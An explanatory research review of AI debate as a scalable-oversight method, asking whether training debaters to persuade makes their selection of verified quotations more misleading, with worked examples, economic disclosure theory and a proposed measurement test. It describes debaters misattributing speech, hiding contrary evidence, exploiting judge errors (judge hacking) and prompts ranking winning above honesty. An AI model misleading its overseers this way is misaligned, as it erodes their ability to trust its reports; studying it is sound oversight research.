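# Whether training AI debaters to persuade increases selective use of true evidence

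## How AI debate works and how debaters are optimized

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer on their own. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Researchers treat debate as a form of scalable oversight, which aims to give reliable feedback to systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

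In many experiments, debaters can quote from a source that the judge cannot read, and software checks that the quotations are real. Debaters therefore cannot pass off invented quotations as genuine, but they can still choose which passages to show. Selective use of true evidence means choosing genuine evidence for its effect on the judge and leaving out evidence that would weaken that effect. All advocates do this to some extent, and it may be harmless. Selection is misleading when it leaves the judge further from the truth than the full evidence would. Developers reward debaters for winning, and researchers disagree about whether this makes their selection more misleading or more informative.

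### Why researchers proposed debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to address the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks, people can't reliably judge the result either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to spot. In a debate, a second model tries to point out the flaw. Its criticism may also be flawed, so the first model can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point small enough for a person to settle.

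Both debaters receive a question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements. The judge picks a winner, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In the original example, which concerns a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists the beaches, temperatures and fares. Debate leaves out most of the evidence by design, because the judge follows a single line of argument to its end. The result is informative about all the other possible arguments only if each debater has picked its best one.

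Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regarded whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick computations can solve problems in the class NP by checking a single answer and its supporting evidence. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, which includes NP and which most theorists believe is far larger. Real models do not debate perfectly, and the researchers presented the result only as an analogy.

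"AI Safety via Debate" also considers sources too large to show a judge, such as a huge image or the whole internet. Debaters would reveal small parts of the source, provided they could not falsify what they revealed. In the paper's experiment, two agents revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only a few pixels. The agents could not fake pixels, so they competed by choosing which ones to reveal. With six pixels, the contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This early result is encouraging, though a debater who quotes a sentence can misrepresent its speaker, context or tone, and a pixel has none of these.

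### A debate about a story the judge cannot read

The text version of debate comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which people debated reading-comprehension questions before a judge who could not see the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same setup with language models as debaters. Its questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and concern science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The study kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of readers had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text. One debater defends the correct answer, and the other defends the wrong answer that readers had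 marked as the most plausible. In each of three rounds, both debaters write at the same time, using at most 150 words each, so the judge reads at most 900 words in all.

In one of their transcripts, the question is who a character named Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. According to answer A, which is correct, she goes on a prospecting hike with her neighbour Eddie, they find no radioactivity, and they have lunch. According to answer B, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike. In the first round, A's debater quotes Eddie's hope of finding uranium and the line where they give up and eat their sandwiches. B's debater quotes a long, genuine passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive, but places it on the hike. In the second round, A's debater replies that Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother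 asking him what a radioisotope is. B's debater quotes more of the explanation, then in the last round claims only that Teena is learning throughout the story. The human judge concluded that Eddie explained isotopes at dinner and chose A with 85% confidence.

Debaters put their quotations from the story between tags. Software checks whether each tagged quotation appears word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified or unverified. Quotations without tags count as unverified, and the instructions tell the judge to trust only verified ones. With early versions of the instructions, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, and Khan and colleagues had to rewrite the instructions before the labels made a difference.

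A verified quote guarantees that the words occur in the story, in that order. It does not guarantee any of the following:

- that the debater has named the right speaker or the right scene;
- that the passage is typical of the story, or that the next sentence does not take it back;
- that the passage bears on the question at all.

Judges can infer more from a quotation's highlighting than it establishes. In another transcript, the question is what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, two aliens tell each other their business. Paul is researching a supply of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's speech word for word but attributed it to Paul. Its opponent objected twice but never quoted the neighbouring lines that show who is talking. The judge favoured the wrong answer with 55% confidence and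 cited the highlighting as a reason to trust the attribution.

### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

To find out what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and his co-authors introduced consultancy alongside their debates. In many versions, the judge can ask questions. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge does not know which.

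In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called consultancy "the stand in for RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. As in consultancy, nobody argues the other side. The match is loose because a consultant has to defend a false answer half the time, while an ordinary model does not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore describes consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF.

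A consultant can easily leave out contrary evidence. One had to argue that a stranger unknown to the townspeople was using a false name, when he was actually a visitor from another star. It quoted several residents who had never heard of him and left out a line about centuries of travel between stars. The judge grew suspicious and asked about other explanations, but the consultant never mentioned the line. Khan and colleagues observe that a judge in this position can hardly tell an honest consultant who has no contrary evidence from one who is hiding it.

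### Selecting the most persuasive argument

The cheaper way to make a debater more persuasive leaves the model itself unchanged. In best-of-N, the debater writes N versions of its argument and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. Khan and his co-authors, who used N = 16 in their main comparisons, did it in this order:

1. The debater, which has read the story, writes N candidate arguments for the current round. A fairly high sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes them differ.
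2. The software labels the quotations in each candidate.
3. Each candidate goes into the transcript beside a dummy reply, which merely asserts that the opponent's own answer is best.
4. The scoring model, which has not read the story, reads this transcript and estimates how likely the debater's answer is to be correct.
5. The candidate with the highest estimate enters the real debate. The rest disappear.

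In one published example, two candidate arguments support the claim that a narrator does not see a trickster as a hero. Their scores correspond to probabilities of about 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first is selected. At this stage, no real opponent has answered either argument. A scoring model that is not given the story also has no direct way to penalize an argument for what it omits.

Khan and colleagues tried a second technique, sometimes together with best-of-N, in which another model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. This critic does have access to the story. Its instructions call for selective use of true evidence, since they include telling the debater to remove any quotation that accidentally helps the other side and suggesting a replacement.

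### Training on the judge's verdict

The other approach changes the debater's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. In self-play training, the model debates copies of itself, and the judge's verdict is the reward.

Arnesen and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4-Turbo debaters. They then trained it through self-play. Each time one designated side spoke, they sampled two alternative speeches and continued the debate separately from each. After two of these turns, they had four transcripts and three pairs of alternative speeches. A judge model, a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts, rated each transcript by its confidence in the designated side. A speech's score was the average confidence over all the transcripts that contained it.

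The weights then changed through a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs. For two speeches with scores C₀ and C₁, the training target was

P(speech 0 preferred) = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how strongly a difference in score counts. The debate runs used γ = 7. If the speeches score 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 80%. Training raises the probability of the first speech relative to the second to bring the model's implied preference closer to that figure, while a penalty discourages drift from the starting model. The researchers generated 7,512 such pairs from 1,252 questions, generated as many again with the updated model, and retrained the starting model on both sets.

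Reinforcement learning can use the verdict more directly. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman gave a simple example in which the judge is 75% confident in answer A, so A's debater gets a small positive reward and B's debater a small negative one. In a recent large example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with no hidden text. The model plays both a generator that proposes a solution and a critic that attacks it. A weaker, fixed judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. The two 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old, and even the Gemini models are no longer current.

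None of these rewards contains a term for honesty or completeness. In the hidden-text setting, a reader who has not seen the source gives the score that decides which argument is kept. An omission lowers that score only if the reader suspects something is missing or the opponent supplies it.

Debaters' instructions vary separately from their rewards. Khan's basic prompt offers debaters points for exposing an opponent's misleading quotes, which gives them some reason to quote fairly, but only as a way to win. Khan's prompt for debates in which the judge asks live questions adds that winning is "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also prompts its debaters to put winning first. Kenton and colleagues tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still earned whatever share of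 the votes the generator lost.

### Three measures of success

Persuasiveness is how often a judge sides with a debater. Over N questions it is the win rate

ω = (number of questions on which the judge picks the debater's answer) / N.

The formula doesn't use the right answer, so researchers can compute it for questions whose answer nobody knows. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so researchers run each debate twice, with the debaters swapping sides, and average the two results. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition.

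Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer after reading the debate. Researchers usually measure it on debates between two copies of one model, so that neither debater is more skilful. In both 2024 experiments, researchers reported that judge accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive.

Proposer accuracy is how often the answer a debater puts forward is correct. It applies only where the debater chooses its position, as the generator does in the DeepMind experiment. Michael said in the talk that the debate results available at the time showed a supervisor becoming more accurate, whereas the aim is to train a more accurate model.

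A consultant's win rate can rise while judge accuracy falls. For example, if a consultant who is right on 50 of 100 questions goes from winning 40 of those and 20 of the others to winning 48 and 42, its win rate rises from 60% to 90%, but judge accuracy falls from 70% to 56%. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues trained their generator without a critic, its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, and the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's errors rather than by being right.

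Judge accuracy can also overstate how well debate works. Models trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues point out that if a debater always did this, the judge would be perfectly accurate. That accuracy would not show how debaters choose evidence when they are trying to win. They therefore tuned their prompts for persuasiveness rather than judge accuracy.

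Debaters' use of evidence has to be measured separately. Both 2024 teams counted quotations, which shows how much of the story a debater puts before the judge but not whether the chosen passages fairly represent the rest. A rise in judge accuracy is only indirect evidence that they do.

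## When choosing among true facts misleads a judge

Training could change a debater's use of evidence in four ways, separately or together:

- The debater may invent more evidence. Quotation checks catch this as far as the wording goes.
- It may quote more of the source.
- It may quote passages that bear more closely on the question.
- It may quote passages that give the judge a false picture of the source.

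If a trained debater quotes twice as much, it may be telling the judge more about the source or misleading the judge at greater length. Only the second is misleading selection, and you can't tell them apart by counting quotes.

The prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tells debaters to prioritize sources with strong evidence for their stance and warns of deductions for misrepresenting evidence. A debater can follow both instructions and still leave out every source that supports the other side.

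Some true quotations mislead because they are taken out of context. In the Tangier debate, the narrator's speech seemed to be about Paul when quoted without the neighbouring lines. In other cases, each quote means what it seems to mean, but the selection does not represent the text as a whole. Restoring the paragraph around each quote does not correct this.

### A worked example with ten passages

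Suppose ten passages in a text bear on a question. Seven favour the correct answer and three favour the wrong one. The judge starts at odds of 1:1, and each passage it reads doubles the odds for the answer that passage favours, regardless of what else the judge has read. The judge takes every passage at face value and draws no conclusion from the absence of passages it isn't shown.

The full text multiplies the odds by 2⁷/2³ = 16, so a judge who reads all of it gives the correct answer odds of 16:1, or 94%. In the worst case of consultancy, a lone advocate of the wrong answer quotes only the three passages that support it. The quotations are all genuine, but the judge now gives the correct answer odds of 1:8, or 11%.

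If there is also an opponent and each side shows one quote, the quotes cancel out and the judge stays at 50%. That is far better than 11%, but the judge has learned nothing about the question. Two passages drawn at random would do better. The average passage moves the odds by (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 doublings towards the correct answer, so two move them by 0.8 doublings, to about 1.74:1 or 64%.

Allowing more quotes does not help the judge at first. With two or three quotes each, the judge is still at 50%, because the debater with the wrong answer can match its opponent quote for quote. With five quotes each, that debater runs out after three, so the odds reach 32:8 in favor of the right answer and the judge is at 80%. Eight passages drawn at random would do better, putting the judge at about 90%.

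The result changes if one passage is much stronger than the rest. If one of the seven passages for the correct answer multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 2, and each debater chooses one quote, the odds are 16:2 and the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 89%. Drawing two passages at random gives only about 73%, because the draw includes the strong passage just a fifth of the time, whereas a competent debater always picks it. If the strong passage favours the wrong answer instead, competent debaters leave the judge at 11%.

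The table also compares unskilled and skilled debaters, which is relevant to training. An unskilled debater picks at random among the passages that favour its side, and a skilled one picks the strongest. Both debaters in a match have the same skill. The figures for random and unskilled choices use the average shift in doublings, as above.

| Where the strongest passage lies | Full text | Two random passages | One quote each, unskilled debaters | One quote each, skilled debaters |
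|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages are equally strong | 94% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| It favours the correct answer | 99% | 73% | 57% | 89% |
| It favours the wrong answer | 67% | 53% | 33% | 11% |

When both sides choose which evidence to present, the judge therefore does better if the strongest evidence favours the truth, and worse if each side's best evidence is equally strong. The harm is greatest when the text as a whole supports one answer but its most striking passage supports the other. The same improvement in debaters' skill at choosing evidence has opposite effects in the last two rows. We cannot tell from the example which row describes most real questions.

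### What a judge can infer from silence

The judge in the example is naive. Economists who study the disclosure of verifiable information often assume a sceptical judge instead, who asks why an advocate has not shown more. Their benchmark is the unravelling principle. When sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers assume that a silent seller's product is bad, so every seller whose product is better than the worst has a reason to disclose its quality.

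The lone advocate would not mislead a sceptical judge. Suppose the judge knows that the text contains ten relevant passages of equal strength and that the advocate may show as many as it likes. If the advocate shows only three, the judge can infer that the remaining seven favour the other answer, because the advocate would have shown any that supported its own. The judge then reaches odds of 16:1 for the other answer without reading those seven.

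Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition. For a decision-maker who lacks sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for either.

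Debate is a favourable case on this point because the debaters' interests are fully opposed. But the result is about getting all the relevant information out, and a cap on quotations prevents that whatever the debaters want. In the ten-passage example, where each debater can quote only one passage, the judge still learns nothing.

A cap also weakens scepticism. An advocate limited to one quote shows one whether it has three supporting passages or nine, so the judge can infer very little from the missing ones. The judge can infer even less without knowing how much evidence exists. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) concludes that a receiver who can't verify whether data were omitted, or how much the sender saw, gets an unclear message, though good evidence partly offsets this. Judges in the hidden-text setting face both problems, since debaters can show only a little of the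 story and the judges cannot tell how many other passages the debaters passed over.

People are not as sceptical of selected evidence as they should be, even when they know how many pieces the sender has and how many the sender can show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender saw a set of true signals about an unknown value and could show some of them to a receiver, who then guessed the value. The sender wanted a high guess and the receiver wanted an accurate one. The sender could show at most one signal or at most three, and had either exactly that many to choose from, or 10, or 50. Both participants knew how many signals the sender had and how many could be shown.

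Receivers became more sceptical as senders had more signals to choose from, but their guesses were too high in every version. They made mistakes of similar size when senders hid bad signals and when senders picked out good ones. Picking caused more error overall because senders did it far more often. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to send as many signals as they are allowed would achieve little when they have many to choose from, because almost all of them already do. A rule that made debaters quote more but still let them choose the quotes could fail for the same reason.

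A minority of the senders held back their best signals when the true value was low, apparently to avoid deceiving the receiver. This made the senders' messages more informative than the theory predicted. A debater rewarded only for the verdict has no incentive to hold back, so training could remove any such restraint it starts with. This is an inference from an experiment on people, with a single sender and no opponent.

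Selected evidence can be more informative than random evidence, even with one advocate. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with the highest values from a larger sample, when the evaluator knows how the values were selected. If the noise in the data follows a normal distribution, the highest values cluster closely together and the evaluator learns more from them than from random ones. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, extreme values are more common and the highest ones are more scattered, so the evaluator learns less from them than from a random sample.

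Similarly, the best passage a debater can find is probably informative only if true claims reliably have better supporting passages than false ones. If a long text contains a stray sentence supporting almost any claim, the judge learns little from seeing one. In either case, the judge has to know roughly how hard the debater searched, and best-of-N changes that without the judge's knowledge.

Suspicion that a party has withheld evidence can also lead a judge to worse decisions. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. Without suitable safeguards, the court made worse decisions when one party could question the other to persuade the court that the other had withheld something relevant. A debater might likewise win by accusing an honest opponent of omissions.

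### Debaters who can reveal only true facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, put selection at the centre of a mathematical model of AI debate. They describe a world by a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and a question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those features. The model rests on these assumptions:

- Both debaters know every feature of the world.
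- Each debater chooses its own answer, and then the two take turns revealing one feature at a time.
- They reveal only true features. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because an opponent could point to a lie and the judge could check it.
- The judge has patience for N features from each debater.
- The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each feature, but treats the features as if nobody had chosen them.
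- A debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

The hidden-text setting is much like this model, except that researchers usually assign the debaters' answers, and the debaters can argue as well as quote.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, optimal debaters give the correct answer. Either debater could reveal all of those features alone, so neither gains by hiding anything. This guarantee disappears with N + 1 relevant features. The error can then be as large as possible in the worst case, and for some questions it averages one half, which is no better than always answering "50%".

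Kovařík and Carey built questions that produce these failures. One type asks whether every condition on a list holds. Suppose the list has ten conditions, all true, and the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. An honest debater with five turns can confirm five of them, which leaves the judge thinking there is a 1 in 32 chance that all ten hold. The opponent only has to avoid mentioning the other five. Another type asks whether an odd or even number of features are switched on. The judge stays at 50% until the last feature is revealed, and either debater can keep it hidden.

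In another type, called distracting evidence, a debater reveals a true fact that seems to rule out the correct answer, and the opponent has to spend a turn revealing another true fact that explains it away. In harder versions, one objection takes several turns to answer. A dishonest debater can repeat this until the judge loses patience. The facts are all relevant, but these exchanges leave no room for other things the judge needs to hear.

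The model is kinder to debate when each feature is a separate piece of evidence, as in the ten-passage example. The strengths of the pieces then add up on a logarithmic scale, which here means counting doublings of the odds. Each debater reveals its strongest pieces. The judge's error is

error = (strength of the evidence for the correct answer left unshown) − (strength of the evidence for the wrong answer left unshown).

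In the original example, where each side shows one quote, one side leaves out six doublings and the other leaves out two. The difference of four doublings makes the judge's odds wrong by a factor of 16, which is the gap between 1:1 and 16:1. The judge's belief is wrong only when the two sides leave out unequal amounts, however much is missing in total.

The formula also shows that a judge can misjudge the strength of the evidence and still pick the correct answer. If one passage for the correct answer multiplies the odds by 16, the full text gives odds of 128:1, and one quote from each debater gives 8:1. The judge's odds are again too low by a factor of 16, but at 8:1 the judge picks the correct answer. At the 1:1 odds in the earlier example, the judge can only guess. Measuring accuracy alone would give these two debates very different scores, although the error about the evidence is the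 same size in both.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If reversing the order of the speakers changes the result substantially, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a stable result doesn't show that the debate is close to the truth, because with separate pieces of evidence the order makes no difference and the judge can still be wrong by a factor of 16.

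They also list "selective provision of evidence" among the possible failures of debate, next to stalling, manipulation and collusion. One remedy they mention is a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, though they acknowledge that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

### Why a word limit favours extreme evidence

Economic models disagree about how well a naive judge does when both sides select. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and treats selected evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. This result may not carry over to debaters in the hidden-text setting, because the model's litigants pay to produce evidence, while the debaters already have the whole source and presenting evidence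 from it only uses up words.

The cost of disclosing evidence can also hurt the judge. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, under some conditions each sender reveals less when the others reveal more, so a receiver can be worse off with more senders.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider what happens to space that an advocate does not use, which may matter more for debate. In their example, a fifth of observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the audience's estimate to be high, the other wants it to be low, and the audience averages the observations it sees. If the first advocate shows only 9s and the second shows the same number of 4s, the audience's estimate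 is 6.5.

Now suppose that each observation has a fixed space, which stays blank if the advocate withholds the observation. The advocate for a high number can fill only a fifth of its spaces, while the advocate for a low number can fill four fifths. With many observations, the audience then sees 9s and 4s in their true proportions and arrives at 5. If advocates may move their unused space to observations they like, the answer goes back to 6.5. More generally, when advocates can move space freely, the audience's answer no longer depends on the truth, but only on the most extreme observations possible and on how the space is divided between the two sides.

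A debater with a word limit has this freedom, since it can use all 150 words on its best passage whether the story contains one such passage or twenty. The judge can't tell from the quotation how common such passages are. Cao and Sun did not study AI debate, and real debaters can partly fix this problem by telling the judge that a passage is unusual. But the judge has to take that claim on trust, because quotation checks don't cover it.

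### A direct test of misleading selection

None of this theory establishes what trained debaters actually do. The following test is a proposal for measuring it, and not an established benchmark.

Take a debater before and after training and assign it the wrong answer to the same set of questions. Fix the number of words it may quote and accept only verified quotes. Then remove its arguments, so that the quotes alone affect the judge, and measure the displacement

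D = log₂(O_full / O_quotes).

O_full is the odds that a judge gives the correct answer after reading the whole text. O_quotes is the odds that a comparable judge gives the correct answer after reading only the quotes. D is the number of times O_quotes would have to double to equal O_full, so a larger D means the quotes shifted the judge further towards the wrong answer.

Length has to be fixed because adding quotes can raise D even when the debater is no more selective. In the original ten-passage example, one quote for the wrong answer gives D = 5 and three quotes give D = 7. When length is fixed, a change in D reflects a change in which passages the debater chooses. In the version where the strongest passage favours the wrong answer, a single quote gives D = 3 on average from an unskilled debater and D = 5 from a skilled one.

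D also rises when a debater stops wasting words on irrelevant passages, so a rise in D is not enough to show that debates have become more misleading. Another judge should read the quotes from both sides together, again without the arguments. Selection has become more misleading overall if those quotes leave the judge further from the full-text verdict than the quotes chosen before training did. It has become more informative if they leave the judge closer, even if the debater with the wrong answer now makes a stronger case.

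The other half of the test measures how often context changes which answer a quote seems to support. Readers first see each quote alone, without knowing whether it comes from the trained or the untrained debater, and say which answer it supports. They then see the surrounding paragraph and answer again. The reversal rate is the share of quotes for which their answer switches. This would detect the speech wrongly attributed to Paul if the paragraph shows who is talking, but it would miss a passage that another chapter contradicts, so the test also needs D.

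Existing studies, including the two 2024 experiments and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, measure similar things. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer in one respect, because it records each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. This shows how far a debate moves a judge from a prior belief, whereas D measures movement from the verdict on the full evidence. The debaters in that study also had no hidden text to select from. None of these studies appears to report displacement from a full-text verdict or a reversal rate, though others may.

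The test needs someone who can read the whole source and judge it well. That is feasible for a short story, but not for the questions debate is meant for. Kovařík and Carey offer a partial substitute when the pieces of evidence are independent, their number is known, and debaters show their strongest evidence first. No unseen piece can then be stronger than the last one shown by the side it supports, which limits how far the judge can be from the truth. If there are ten equally strong passages and each debater quotes one, the limit is eight doublings, while the actual error is four.

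## The case that training to persuade brings out better evidence

To win more often, a debater can invent evidence, but quotation checks expose invented wording. It can write more forcefully, but its opponent can do the same. It can also search the source for passages that support its answer more strongly. Supporters of debate training expect this search to be the easiest way to win, and they expect the debater with the correct answer to find more support. If they are right, training both debaters to win helps the truthful side more and gives the judge better evidence.

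Arnesen and colleagues argue that empty tricks should not matter much. If repetition sways the judge equally whichever answer it supports, teaching both debaters to repeat themselves gives neither side an advantage, so it should not improve the judge's accuracy. If accuracy rises with training, the debaters have probably learned something that works better for true answers than for false ones.

All of this depends on true answers having stronger evidence. In the earlier ten-passage example, skilled selection helped the judge when the strongest passage supported the correct answer and hurt when it supported the wrong one. Supporters expect the strongest evidence to support the correct answer on most questions.

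### Choosing evidence without arguing about it

Two early experiments let agents select evidence but not comment on it. In the 2018 pixel game, Irving and colleagues had one debater choose pixels to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. The figures given earlier were for six pixels. With four, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% when debaters chose them, which is also higher than its accuracy with six random pixels. These debaters were not trained. They searched ahead through possible moves for pixels that would sway this particular judge, which is closer to best-of-N than to self-play training.

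Part of the gain may come from the format, since a debate narrows ten possible digits to the two in dispute. The rest of the gain fits the supporters' argument well. An image of a 7 probably has ink where a 1 would have none, and the honest debater only needs to find it, while the dishonest debater has to argue for a 1 using pixels from a 7.

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, applied the idea to text. They trained agents to pick the sentences from a passage that would most convince a question-answering model of a given answer when it saw those sentences instead of the whole passage. The agents could not add their own words. The selected sentences also made the supported answer seem more plausible to judges the agents had not trained against, both other models and people. People could answer questions correctly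 from agent-selected sentences that made up about a fifth of the passage.

The finding about people is encouraging for debate because agents trained only to convince picked out much of what a reader needed. The finding about other judges is more ambiguous. An agent supporting a wrong answer also learns to pick convincing sentences, and if those sentences also convince people, it has found misleading evidence that generalizes.

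### Twenty debaters in a tournament

Khan and colleagues studied debaters that could both argue and quote. They built 20 from four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters were the plain model. Others used best-of-N, with N up to 32, or critique-and-refinement, the rewriting technique described earlier. A few used both.

In the tournament, each debater met four opponents and argued both sides of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

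ω₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Plain Claude 2.1 has a rating of 0 by definition. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 across the three judge models tested, so the rating formula predicts that it beats plain Claude 2.1 in 69% of debates.

The researchers also rated each debater separately for arguing for the correct answer and for the wrong one. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. This gap determines the judge's expected accuracy when a debater faces a copy of itself. For example, a gap of 200 points implies a judge accuracy of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 76%.

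To measure the judges' accuracy directly, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were less accurate judges of the same debates, but their accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings.

In the main comparison of debate with consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling served as both the debaters and the consultants. The judges were either GPT-4-Turbo or people, and the 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit.

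| What the judge saw | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap.

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because best-of-N helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. Supporters of debate can point out that the same models, stories and selection method gave opposite results once there was an opponent. But the consultancy result also means that selecting for persuasiveness does make a model better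 at defending falsehoods. The contrast with debate may also be exaggerated, since Arnesen and colleagues note that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

The tournament is weaker evidence about optimization than it first appears, because a debater's rating depended mostly on which model it used. Best-of-N greatly helped the weakest model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose best-of-16 version beat its plain version in 77% of debates. It made little difference among the strongest debaters. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its best-of-4 version only 53% of the time, and going beyond 16 brought no clear gain. The trend across all 20 debaters therefore partly reflects differences between good and poor models, and a good model may simply understand the story better. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend's direction ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4.

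The human results have a similar limit. In a separate experiment with 32 questions, people judged debates between copies of Claude 2.1 and between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with some best-of-N selection. They were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated those debaters 139 points apart, so people and model judges are apparently persuaded by different things.

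### What stronger debaters quote

Khan and colleagues also counted quotations in the debates between copies. For every base model, debaters with best-of-N or critique-and-refinement used more verified quotes than the plain version. Stronger debaters preferred long verified quotes, while weaker ones were more likely to repeat a quote or make one up. The researchers counted a quote as made up if it was longer than seven words and shared no phrase with the story. GPT-4-Turbo quoted especially accurately, and the Claude models used shorter quotes more often.

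The rules explain some of this, because the scoring model that chose among the drafts was told, like the judge, to trust only verified quotes. Best-of-N would therefore favour drafts with verified quotes even if those quotes were no more informative. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes to decide. A debater facing such judges has the same good reason to use accurate quotes whether its answer is right or wrong.

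A comparison of debates with and without quotes supports this view more strongly. GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16 could present only quotes, only arguments, or both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, because debaters with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotes alone than with both, so letting debaters explain their quotes in their own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Accuracy followed the same pattern in consultancy.

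This was the closest either 2024 team came to testing selection by itself. If wrong answers had many convincing quotes to support them, quotes alone should have badly misled the judge, especially in consultancy, where no one replies with opposing quotes. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. This judge did better, either because consultants with wrong answers had little to quote or because the judge could tell that their quotes were weak.

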